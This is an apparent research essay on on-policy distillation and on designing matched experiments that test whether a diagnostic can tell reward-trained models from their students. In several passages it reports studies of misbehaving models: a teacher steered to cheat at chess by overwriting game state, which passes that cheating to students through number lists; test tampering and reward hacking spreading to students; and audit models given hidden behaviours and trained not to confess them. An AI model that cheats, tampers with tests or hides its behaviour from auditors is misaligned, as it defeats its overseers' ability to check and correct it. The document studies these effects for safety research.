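The teachers with further reinforcement learning taught at least as well on problems they had failed as on problems they had solved. A problem counted as failed after one wrong attempt, so the teachers could probably have solved some of these. Even so, the result is hard to explain if the students were learning correct answers.

The paper's explanation is that students learn where in a solution to spread probability over several next tokens. It measures this with the *entropy* of the next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. Entropy rises where the reasoning could branch and falls where the next step is obvious.

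To test whether the teacher's pattern of uncertainty explains the benefit, the researchers built an artificial teacher from the student itself. They kept the student's ranking of tokens at every position but adjusted the temperature until the entropy equalled JustRL's. An unmodified copy would have taught the student nothing, because the two would already agree. After 100 steps, the student gained 2.2 points from the artificial teacher, compared with 4.8 from JustRL. The pattern of uncertainty seems to account for a good part of the benefit, though the experiments cover only small models and mathematics.

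JustRL differs from the student's starting checkpoint only by its reinforcement learning, so the pattern the student inherited came from that reinforcement learning. But the student both learned and showed the pattern on mathematics. This is ordinary skill transfer, and it doesn't show that JustRL's habits would pass to a student through unrelated data.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* used the same student and also used JustRL as a teacher. The student's accuracy on problems from three years of a mathematics competition rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, but it didn't learn to solve any new ones. With enough attempts, the untrained student could solve 73 of the problems, and the trained student solved 65 of those and no others. The untrained student had more attempts at some problems, so the drop from 73 to 65 may not be a real loss.

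The same paper describes a student that learned to get high scores from its teacher and collapsed. The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, learned from the scores of Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, and developed a habit that its teacher rarely shows.

| | Accuracy | Responses cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
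| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The student didn't copy this repetition from the teacher's writing. Before training, the researchers had ranked the student's responses by the teacher's average score per token, and the long, repetitive ones were near the top. This is probably because repetitive text is easy to predict, so teacher and student make similar predictions for each next token and the penalty is small. Training made the high-scoring responses more common, and the optimisation looked normal throughout.

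The collapse depended on the combination of teacher and student, since two changes raised the average score on four competitions without replacing the teacher. Ignoring responses that reached the length limit raised it from 10.2% to 13.2%, and fine-tuning the student before distillation so that it rarely produced such responses raised it to 16.4%.

Both teachers in the paper's successful runs were reward-trained, whereas Qwen3-4B was a general-purpose model, but the students differed as well. Reward training does not by itself make a teacher's scores reliable, since Wang and colleagues' strongest GRPO-trained teacher scored its student's wrong solutions higher than the correct ones.

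The student inherited a habit from the teacher through the teacher's scores, though the habit barely appears in the teacher's own writing. Comparing the finished models' writing therefore isn't enough to detect this kind of inheritance. An examiner would also need to check how the teacher scores the student's responses.

### What reverse KL leaves behind

On-policy distillation usually minimises reverse KL, which has a strong effect on what gets through. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated facts from skills with an artificial task. Each "fact" is a random table that turns two digits into a third, so the only way to know an entry is to have learned it. The skill is to combine results from separate branches. With $\circ_k$ standing for a lookup in table $k$, the student could already work through a chain such as

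$$((a\circ_1 b)\circ_2 c)\circ_3 d,$$

but not a tree such as

$$(a\circ_1 b)\circ_3(c\circ_2 d),$$

which requires it to hold one result while it works out another.

Tang and Yang trained teachers from the student's own checkpoint on new tables, trees, or both, then distilled them into the student with reverse KL on the student's rollouts. Averaged over four models, students of the teacher trained on trees solved 79.1% of trees with unfamiliar structures, compared with 0.7% for students of an unchanged teacher. Students of the teacher trained on new tables answered only 13.1% of single lookups correctly.

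Switching to forward KL restored much of the factual transfer, whether the teacher or the student generated the rollouts. Reverse KL barely raises the probability of a correct digit when the student assigns it almost no probability. The teacher and student started from the same weights in every case, but under reverse KL that wasn't enough to transfer the facts.

The same weakness can stop a student from learning its teacher's style. Piskorz and colleagues, whose main experiments found little effect of rollout source on forgetting, also showed a Qwen2.5-3B teacher a correct worked answer to each science question and told it to reason only in Spanish. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter students with each combination of rollout source and KL direction, then used GPT-5 to judge whether the students responded in Spanish. In nearly all the set-ups, they did. Only on-policy distillation with reverse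 KL left the student answering mostly in English.

Reverse KL can push a student only weakly toward its teacher's choice of language. Suppose the student starts an answer with an English word with probability 0.999 and a Spanish word with probability 0.001, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95. Forward KL pushes the Spanish word's raw score up by about 0.95, but reverse KL pushes it up by only about 0.01. The student therefore begins in English. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the teacher then assigns high probability to English continuations, because it retains its knowledge of English and the sentence is already under way.

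With off-policy rollouts, the student trains on text that is already in Spanish, and it picked up the language even with reverse KL. The Spanish habit came from a prompt and was visible in every teacher response, so the test doesn't show whether students inherit hidden traits. It also doesn't show that on-policy reverse KL is a general safeguard, since the collapsed Qwen student was trained that way.

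### Suppressed abilities that a fresh student doesn't acquire

Some abilities don't pass to a student at all. *Unlearning* is training meant to rid a model of an ability, such as knowledge useful for making weapons. It often only suppresses the ability, which a little further training brings back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether distillation could make the removal last.

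In one experiment, researchers pretrained one small language model on English and Korean, and another, the *oracle*, on English alone. They then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both matched the oracle closely, even on Korean text. When the researchers then trained all the models on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model learned it quickly, while the other was about as slow as the oracle. An arithmetic experiment, in which multiplication and division were the abilities to remove, showed the same pattern.

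The quick student's ability in Korean came from its own starting weights, not from its teacher, the oracle, which had no such ability. Training the student to imitate the oracle hid the ability without removing it.

A second experiment comes closer to testing whether students inherit a teacher's hidden abilities. Lee and colleagues used standard unlearning methods to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, which left it with a hidden ability in the language, and then distilled that model into a student with random weights. The student copied the teacher's English but learned Korean far more slowly than the teacher relearned it, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean.

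In the experiments with owls and number lists, traits passed mainly between models that started from the same checkpoint. The theorem on shared starting weights gives no reason to expect a student with unrelated weights to move towards its teacher. In the digit experiment, the teacher and student were small image networks that started from the same random weights.

Lee and colleagues also tried starting points in between. They mixed the suppressed model's weights $\theta$ with random noise $N$,

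$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N,$$

and distilled the suppressed model into this damaged copy of itself. The more noise they used (a larger $\alpha$), the more slowly the student relearned the ability, but the longer it took to recover its useful skills. At the strongest setting the method was as resistant to relearning as retraining without the unwanted data, at 60–80% of the computing cost. On a more realistic test with Gemma-2-2B, it also lowered general knowledge scores by nearly 5% on average.

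These results don't show whether starting near the teacher's weights lets a student keep an ability it already had or acquire one through the teacher's outputs. To separate these effects, an experimenter could pretrain a model on English only, teach one copy Korean, then suppress its Korean and use it as the teacher. One student would start from the English-only model and another from random weights, so neither would ever have known Korean. The English-only model might still give its student a head start with any new language, so a control student should start from the same model but copy a teacher that never learned Korean. If the first student then learned Korean faster than the control, the ability must have come through the teacher's outputs.

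In a matched pair, random starting weights reduce the risk that the student inherits habits that aren't visible in the training text, but they do nothing to stop it from learning habits that are.

### Where reward-trained teachers remain untested

The closest test so far of hidden transmission of a habit produced by reward is a chess experiment in *Beyond Owls*. The researchers steered the language model Qwen3.6-27B to cheat against a chess program, for instance by overwriting the state of the game, and chose the steering to maximise a reward for winning and for severe cheating. The steered teacher tried to cheat in nearly every game and won 90.6% of them. It then answered 136,000 requests for numbers. A student with the same base model, trained only on the teacher's token probabilities for those answers, cheated more often than a student of the unsteered model.

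Reward shaped this teacher's behaviour through steering rather than ordinary reinforcement learning of its weights. Steered teachers also seem to pass on traits unusually well, so the result may not apply to a model such as JustRL.

| How the teacher acquired the trait | Trait | What the student learned from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Favourite animal (Cloud and colleagues) | Number lists | Passed on, mainly with shared starting weights |
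| Prompt | Answering in Spanish (Piskorz and colleagues) | Science answers | Passed on, except under on-policy reverse KL |
| Prompt | Attention to the tests (*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*) | Honest code with its reasoning | More hacking |
| Fine-tuning | Deleting things (Dang and colleagues) | Filtered plans for safe tasks | Passed on, very unevenly between runs |
| Fine-tuning | New skill and new facts (Tang and Yang) | Scores on tasks that used them | Skill passed on, few facts under reverse KL |
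| Pretraining, then suppression | Korean, multiplication (Lee and colleagues) | The suppressed model's outputs | Relearned slowly after a random start |
| Steering chosen by reward | Cheating at chess (*Beyond Owls*) | Number lists | Passed on |
| Unknown, possibly reward | Tampering with tests (Khalifa and colleagues) | Solutions with 1.2% visible hacks | Became common after the student's own reinforcement learning |
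| Reinforcement learning | Where to keep options open (*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*) | Scores on mathematics | Passed on |

No experiment in the table tests whether a habit that a teacher learned through reinforcement learning can pass to a student through unrelated data. The results with prompted and fine-tuned teachers make this plausible, at least when teacher and student share starting weights. But reinforcement learning changes the weights less, which may leave a weaker signal, and a habit that appears only in certain situations may not transfer, as with the trigger phrase.

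JustRL, like Kim and colleagues' reward-trained model, would be a good teacher for a test with number lists because its starting checkpoint is public. An experimenter could check whether the student's entropy pattern on mathematics problems moves closer to JustRL's than a control student's does. Entropy can be measured at every token, so this comparison could detect a shift too small to change the student's answers.

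## How to test a training-signal diagnostic on matched pairs

Because students can inherit habits from their teachers, a diagnostic may flag a student as reward-trained even though it learned only from an error signal. One matched pair can't show whether the diagnostic made a mistake or detected an inherited habit. Distinguishing the two requires several kinds of student, trained so that any two differ as little as possible. In a partial precedent from neuroscience, researchers trained networks with known learning rules and checked whether a test could identify which rule was used.

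### A precedent from neuroscience

In *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, Portes, Schmid and Murray simulated a monkey that moves a cursor with its brain activity. A recurrent network of 50 units represented the motor cortex, and a *decoder*, a fixed table of weights, converted the units' activity into a cursor position. Once the network could reach four targets, the researchers changed the decoder and retrained identical copies of the network, one by supervised learning and another by reinforcement learning.

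The two rules differ in how they work out which units to change. A supervised rule has to send the cursor's error back to the units, which requires an estimate of how much each unit moves the cursor. A brain can't read the decoder's weights, so the researchers gave the supervised rule an imperfect estimate, the matrix $M$. The reinforcement rule needs no estimate. It relies on random noise in each unit's activity and strengthens whatever noise increased the reward. On average, this changes the units in the direction set by the true decoder $W$. In the simplest version of the model, the predicted changes in activity are

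$$\Delta h_{\text{supervised}}\propto M\epsilon,\qquad \Delta h_{\text{reward}}\propto \Sigma\,W^{\top}\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error in the cursor's position and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise. If the noise is independent and equally strong in every unit, $\Sigma$ doesn't affect the direction.

Suppose the cursor's position is the sum of two units' activity, so that $W=(1,\,1)$, but the supervised rule uses weights of 1 and 0.2, which underestimate the second unit's effect. Supervised learning should change the second unit a fifth as much as the first, while reinforcement learning should change both equally. If the first unit's activity rises by 0.40 and the second's by 0.12, the cosine between the observed and predicted changes is about 0.996 for supervised learning and 0.88 for reinforcement learning, so the network was probably trained with supervised learning.

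In a recurrent network, activity also depends on activity a moment earlier, so Portes and colleagues predicted changes in the *flow field*, the rule that gives the next step of activity from the current one. They estimated the actual change from 500 trials before learning and 500 after, then averaged its cosine similarity with each prediction. To make the predictions, an experimenter needs the decoder, the noise covariance, recordings of errors and activity from the middle of learning, and $M$, which can be estimated from activity recorded before the decoder changed.

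The method identified both rules when $M$ and the decoder were different enough. It stopped working when the supervised network gradually improved $M$ until $M$ nearly matched the decoder. It also misidentified reward-trained networks when strong cursor feedback dominated their activity, and it couldn't reliably identify supervised networks when the noise was confined to very few dimensions.

The method needs a mismatch between $M$ and the decoder, which is a serious obstacle to using it on language models. These models are trained with backpropagation, which calculates every unit's contribution exactly, so there is no mismatch to detect. Portes and colleagues tested for a biased learning rule, and imitation by backpropagation doesn't have that bias.

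The method also needs recordings made during learning, which can't be obtained from a finished model. The useful part of the precedent is its design, in which researchers train networks from the same starting point using known rules and state in advance what each rule should produce.

### Six kinds of model to compare

An experiment on finished models would need six arms:

1. The reward-trained teacher, which starts from a base checkpoint.
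2. A *shared-weight student*, which starts from the same checkpoint and imitates the teacher's stored rollouts.
3. A *fresh-weight student*, which imitates the same rollouts from random or unrelated starting weights.
4. An *on-policy student*, which starts from the teacher's base checkpoint and learns from the teacher's scores on its own rollouts.
5. A *control student*, which also starts from that checkpoint but imitates an equally skilled source that never learned from reward.
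6. A *retrained student*, which is a shared-weight student after a short period of reinforcement learning.

A few thousand rollouts are far too few to train a language model from random weights, so a language model's fresh-weight student would start from an unrelated pretrained model, ideally one with the same architecture. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) lists seven public models, including OpenLLaMA and Amber, that share LLaMA-2-7B's architecture but were trained independently.

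The control student is the hardest arm to build for language models. It could learn from people's written solutions, or from a model trained on them, but these will differ from the teacher's solutions in style as well as origin. The control student can therefore match the other arms in skill, and perhaps in answer length and format, but probably not in token probabilities. The control is easier to build for a maze, because a shortest-path program can label the best move at every junction without learning from reward. If the teacher also takes the shortest path, it and the program behave alike.

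Any further training might change the diagnostic's score, so the retrained student needs its own control. The experimenter can create one by giving another copy of the shared-weight student the same number of extra updates by on-policy distillation. Both copies then finish by learning from their own rollouts, but only the retrained student learns from a reward. Reinforcement learning may also make the retrained student behave less like the teacher, so the experimenter has to repeat the equivalence test afterwards.

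| Comparison | What it isolates | What to hold equal, besides learning rate, number of updates and adapter type |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and shared-weight student | Last training signal and data source together | Starting weights, prompts, numerical precision |
| Teacher and on-policy student | Last training signal, including how detailed the feedback is | Starting weights, prompts, rollouts per prompt |
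| Shared-weight and on-policy students | Source of the training data | Starting weights, KL direction, use of full probabilities or single tokens |
| Shared-weight and control students | Origin of the behaviour | Starting weights, skill, number and format of rollouts |
| Shared-weight and fresh-weight students | Starting weights, and whatever passes only between related models | Rollouts, architecture, closeness to the teacher |
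| Retrained student and its copy with extra distillation | Last training signal | Earlier imitation, prompts, closeness to the teacher |

The models in each comparison have to share the same learning rate and adapter type. The learning rate strongly affected sparsity and forgetting in the students that Piskorz and colleagues trained, and the adapter type can strongly affect hidden transmission.

Two training runs can't always be matched on both tokens and updates. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions and on computer code with the same number of tokens. The code came in longer pieces, so it took about 700 updates, compared with about 1,850 for the instructions. The stable rank of the total weight change, as a fraction of its maximum, differed by only 0.003 between the two runs. A second code run matched the instruction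 run's number of updates instead, which took at least 2.5 times as many tokens, and its stable rank was 0.020 higher than the first code run's. The choice of which quantity to match had a larger effect than the kind of data. For a matched pair, the safest course is to train some students with the teacher's number of updates and others with its number of tokens, and check that the diagnostic gives the same result for both.

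### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the diagnostic gives higher scores to models that look reward-trained. The table shows the pattern to expect if the score depends on only one property. The last two rows are extra shared-weight students trained at different learning rates. The final column assumes that the diagnostic has learned to associate low learning rates with reward training, as it might from public models.

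| Model | Last training signal | Origin of the behaviour | Data source | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | High | High | High | Middle |
| Shared-weight student | Low | High | Low | Middle |
| Fresh-weight student | Low | High | Low | Middle |
| On-policy student | Low | High | High | Middle |
| Control student | Low | Low | Low | Middle |
| Retrained student | High | High | High | Middle |
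| Shared-weight student, lower rate | Low | High | Low | High |
| Shared-weight student, higher rate | Low | High | Low | Low |

Each explanation produces a different pattern, but telling them apart requires several rows. For instance, the columns for the last signal and the data source differ only in the on-policy student's row.

Real scores may well be intermediate. Shen and colleagues varied the sizes of the teacher and student and the subject of the training problems, and their on-policy students left between 48.6% and 57.1% of their weights unchanged, compared with 77.2% for their reward-trained model. A diagnostic based on sparsity would give such students an intermediate score even at the same learning rate. The experimenter should therefore report the scores, not only how many models pass a threshold.

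Running the diagnostic on the base checkpoint takes little extra work and can show that an apparent signature of training was already there. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a long list of features of which only a few are active at a time, to graph which features in one layer of Qwen3-1.7B were active together with which features in a later layer. In the base model, the top 1% of active later-layer features received 42.7% of the total connection weight. The concentration was much the same in a GRPO-trained version, so someone who looked only at that version might have mistaken it for a sign of reinforcement learning.

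Another useful control is a model trained on meaningless rewards. Altaf did something similar with DPO by randomly swapping half of the preference labels, which left the model with nothing to learn. The stable rank of its update was still 0.055 of the maximum, compared with 0.053 for real preferences. For reinforcement learning, an experimenter could shuffle the rewards among the rollouts for each prompt. A diagnostic that flags the resulting model is probably detecting how the training procedure changes weights, since the rewards could not have selected any useful behaviour.

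### A hypothetical result

In a hypothetical test, an experimenter trains ten teachers, gives each a shared-weight student and a fresh-weight student, and runs a diagnostic that labels each model "reward" or "error". The correct label for a student depends on what the diagnostic is supposed to detect.

| Models | Labelled "reward" | 95% interval for the true rate | Accuracy if the question is the last signal | Accuracy if the question is the origin of the behaviour |
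|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 10 of 10 | 69–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shared-weight students | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 40% | 60% |
| Fresh-weight students | 1 of 10 | 0–45% | 90% | 10% |

If the diagnostic is meant to identify which signal last changed the weights, the six flagged students are false positives. Even so, something connected with the starting weights seems to raise the score. Both groups of students imitated the same rollouts without a reward, so if the diagnostic labelled imitators "reward" too often, or reacted to the visible behaviour, it should have flagged about as many fresh-weight students.

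The shared-weight students may have inherited an internal trait that reward produced in their teachers. In that case, the diagnostic has detected a real effect of reward, but in a model that didn't receive the reward itself. Alternatively, the base checkpoint itself may look reward-trained, perhaps because most of the reward-trained models used to develop the diagnostic descended from it. The control students can help distinguish these explanations because they have the same starting weights but a source that never learned from reward. If the diagnostic also flags about six of ten control students, the checkpoint or the training recipe is the more likely cause. If it flags none or one, inheritance from the teacher becomes much more plausible.

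The low count among fresh-weight students might also mean that they contain a trace of reward in a form the diagnostic can't detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained students to copy unusual habits, such as recommending Italian food, from teachers with a different base model. Although they tried to match how often each student and its teacher showed the habit, tools that examine activations were much worse at revealing it in students than in teachers. The experimenter could check for such a trace by training a new version of the diagnostic on some fresh-weight students and testing it on others.

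Even the difference between six flagged shared-weight students and one flagged fresh-weight student is less certain than it looks, because it depends on which students share a teacher. If the flagged fresh-weight student shares a teacher with a flagged shared-weight student, only five pairs have different labels, and the shared-weight student is the flagged one in all five. The chance of that is 1 in 32 if either student in a pair is equally likely to be flagged. If the flagged fresh-weight student has a different teacher from all six, seven pairs have different labels and the split is six to one. Under the same assumption, the chance of a split at least that uneven in this direction is 1 in 16. The experimenter has to report results for each pair, because the two cases have the same totals.

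### Counting training runs, not prompts

A diagnostic might run 1,000 prompts through each of five teachers and their five students. This gives 10,000 measurements but only five independent pairs, because every measurement from one model reflects the same chance variation in its training. Adding prompts makes each model's score more precise, but doesn't show how much that score would change if someone retrained the model with a different random seed.

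The simplest suitable test counts the pairs in which the teacher scores higher than its student. If the diagnostic were guessing, each pair would come out right with probability one half, so the chance of ranking all five correctly is

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^5=\tfrac1{32}\approx0.031.$$

This is a one-sided sign test, and the result is significant at the usual 5% level. Four correct pairs out of four would not be, since the chance of getting them all right by guessing is 1 in 16. Allowing for one wrong ranking requires at least eight pairs, where the chance of guessing seven or more correctly is 9 in 256, or about 0.035.

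Chen and colleagues measured how much repeated training runs can differ. They compared the 10,000 strongest connections in each feature graph on a scale from 0 (identical sets) to 1 (nothing in common). Supervised fine-tuning moved the graph 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model, but two runs of the same fine-tuning with different seeds were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. Anyone who compared only one fine-tuned model with its base would have attributed all of the difference to the training method.

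They also proved a limit on how strongly a few runs can show that fine-tuning had an effect. Suppose it had none beyond ordinary variation between runs, so that the base model was effectively one more run. With four fine-tuned models, the base would then be the odd one out of five with a probability of up to one in five. With $k$ fine-tuned models, this argument can't give a probability below $1/(k+1)$, however much the base differs from them. Comparing every pair of runs produces more numbers but doesn't lower the limit.

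Two groups of runs allow a stronger conclusion. If $n_1$ runs of one method and $n_2$ of another are interchangeable, the probability that their results fall into ranges that don't overlap is at most

$$\frac{2\,n_1!\,n_2!}{(n_1+n_2)!}.$$

If the training recipe had no effect, four runs of each recipe would separate completely, in either direction, with a probability of 1 in 35. Chen and colleagues found such a separation between supervised fine-tuning and DPO after 29 updates each, although the DPO models were only 0.032 to 0.036 from the base. The difference between the two recipes is therefore probably real, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal, because neither group learned to copy the other.

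The pairs in a sign test must also be independent. Five students of one teacher provide evidence about only that teacher. Using five teachers trained from one base checkpoint is better, but the conclusions still apply only to that checkpoint. Thakur and Khoury make the same point about calibrating their weight-lineage test, where the effective sample size depends on the number of independently trained ancestors, not the number of comparisons.

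Hardware can also add variation. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt a graph on a different type of graphics processor, it changed about as much as it would have in a new training run. Their earlier measurements, which mixed processor types, seemed to show that DPO's effect grew with more training. At three training lengths, 0, 2 and 4 of the four models fell outside the range of reruns. On a single type of processor the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and the researchers withdrew the claim. Teachers and students should therefore be tested on the same hardware.

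### Testing on tasks, algorithms and families left out of development

A diagnostic developed on Qwen models that learned mathematics with GRPO may detect features of Qwen, mathematics or GRPO instead of the training signal. The experimenter should fix the diagnostic and its threshold, then test it on new pairs that differ in each of these respects. The new pairs could include models that learned coding, teachers trained with PPO, students trained with a different KL direction, and teachers and students from a model family not used in development. A teacher and all its students must go in the same set, either development or test. Otherwise the diagnostic could identify a test model by its similarity to a related model used in development.

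*Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* shows how such tests can work. Nayebi and colleagues trained 1,056 networks with four learning rules. Their best classifier identified the learning rule almost as well for new architectures, and for new combinations of batch size and data order, as for familiar ones. It did less well on new tasks, and transferred worst to networks trained without labels and to shallow networks trained on small images. It could also separate two learning rules that produced similar accuracy, so it wasn't just recognising the more accurate networks.

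However, none of the four rules used a reward. Two were standard optimizers and two were alternatives to backpropagation. The classifiers also had measurements from throughout training, and averaging these over time made some classifiers less accurate. The study is therefore a good example of how to design a held-out test, but it gives little reason to expect such a test to succeed on finished models.

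### Collections of models with known histories

No published study appears to have run the full test on language models. Chen and colleagues came closest by comparing supervised, DPO and GRPO models trained from the same base, with repeated runs of each kind of training. But their models weren't matched in behaviour. The GRPO models were also trained so lightly that none differed more from the base than the GRPO runs differed from one another. The researchers report this as a failure to detect an effect, not as evidence that there was none.

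Several groups have released models with documented training, mostly to test tools that search for hidden behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They installed each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using either ordinary fine-tuning or Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from stored good and bad examples. None of these models learned from scores for its own new rollouts, so AuditBench can't test whether a diagnostic distinguishes training on reward from training on error. It could still show whether a diagnostic wrongly flags KTO, although KTO used half the learning rate of the fine-tuning.

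The documented behaviour also needs checking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B did.

Szablewski and colleagues came closer to matched behaviour. They released 61 models trained by seven methods to show one of three habits, and most showed their habit at a rate within 6 percentage points of a reference model's. They also released 96 students, one of them incoherent, and gave every student a different base model from its teacher's to avoid hidden transmission. The collection therefore has fresh-weight students but no shared-weight ones. Its teachers learned their habits through prompts, supervised training or DPO, not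 from scored rollouts.

Both models in a matched pair should pass tests of general ability as well as share the same habit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined this collection in *How to train your model organism* and found two models that each showed the same false belief about baking about 71% of the time, but one of them fell into repetition in ordinary conversation. Across 19 models, the logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were predictions of the next token, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A diagnostic built on such a tool might therefore separate models by damage rather than by training signal.

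Collections that include reward-trained models usually put them at the end of a sequence of training stages. *WildTrace* (2026) gives full settings for OLMo 3 models that went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then 450 steps of GRPO. The supervised stage had a learning rate 80 times that of the GRPO stage. *Coopshift* (2026) lists 21 public checkpoints from seven families, with a base, a supervised and a later version of each. DeepSeekMath's later version was trained with GRPO, while those of at least four other families were trained with DPO. These models could provide new families for a held-out test, but their stages differ in much more than the training signal. The reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues compared have the same problem. GPT-OSS-20B, the one trained directly by reinforcement learning, had also learned to reason about written safety policies, unlike the three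 distilled models.

Anyone using public checkpoints should confirm that each one was trained from its stated base. Altaf found that the released supervised version of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of the base model, so the two didn't share their initial weights. A checkpoint on a separate branch had a cosine of 0.995 with the supervised version and was probably its real base. The mistake would have been easy to miss, because the stable rank of the difference between the unrelated models was 0.077 of the maximum, almost the same as the 0.080 for the real update.

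A lineage test can confirm which students share weights with their teachers. Thakur and Khoury multiply the input and output matrices of each block in a network, remove a component common to all trained networks of this kind, and compare what remains. In their tests on small GPT-2 models, every descendant scored at least 0.855 out of 1 against its ancestor, while students distilled from fresh weights averaged 0.002. In the six-arm experiment, a shared-weight student should score close to 1 against its teacher and a fresh-weight student close to 0.

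*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) may contain a nearly matched pair. It reports that Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 35.6% on school mathematics problems as a base model, 48.5% after reinforcement learning and 45.1% after distillation. It also reports 47.5% for a reward-trained teacher of the same size. The earlier 1.5-billion-parameter pair from Kim, Shrestha and colleagues is about as close in accuracy, and its two models definitely share starting weights. Either recipe would be a practical starting point, but an experimenter would have to repeat the teacher's reinforcement learning at least five times, because a released pair counts as only one run.
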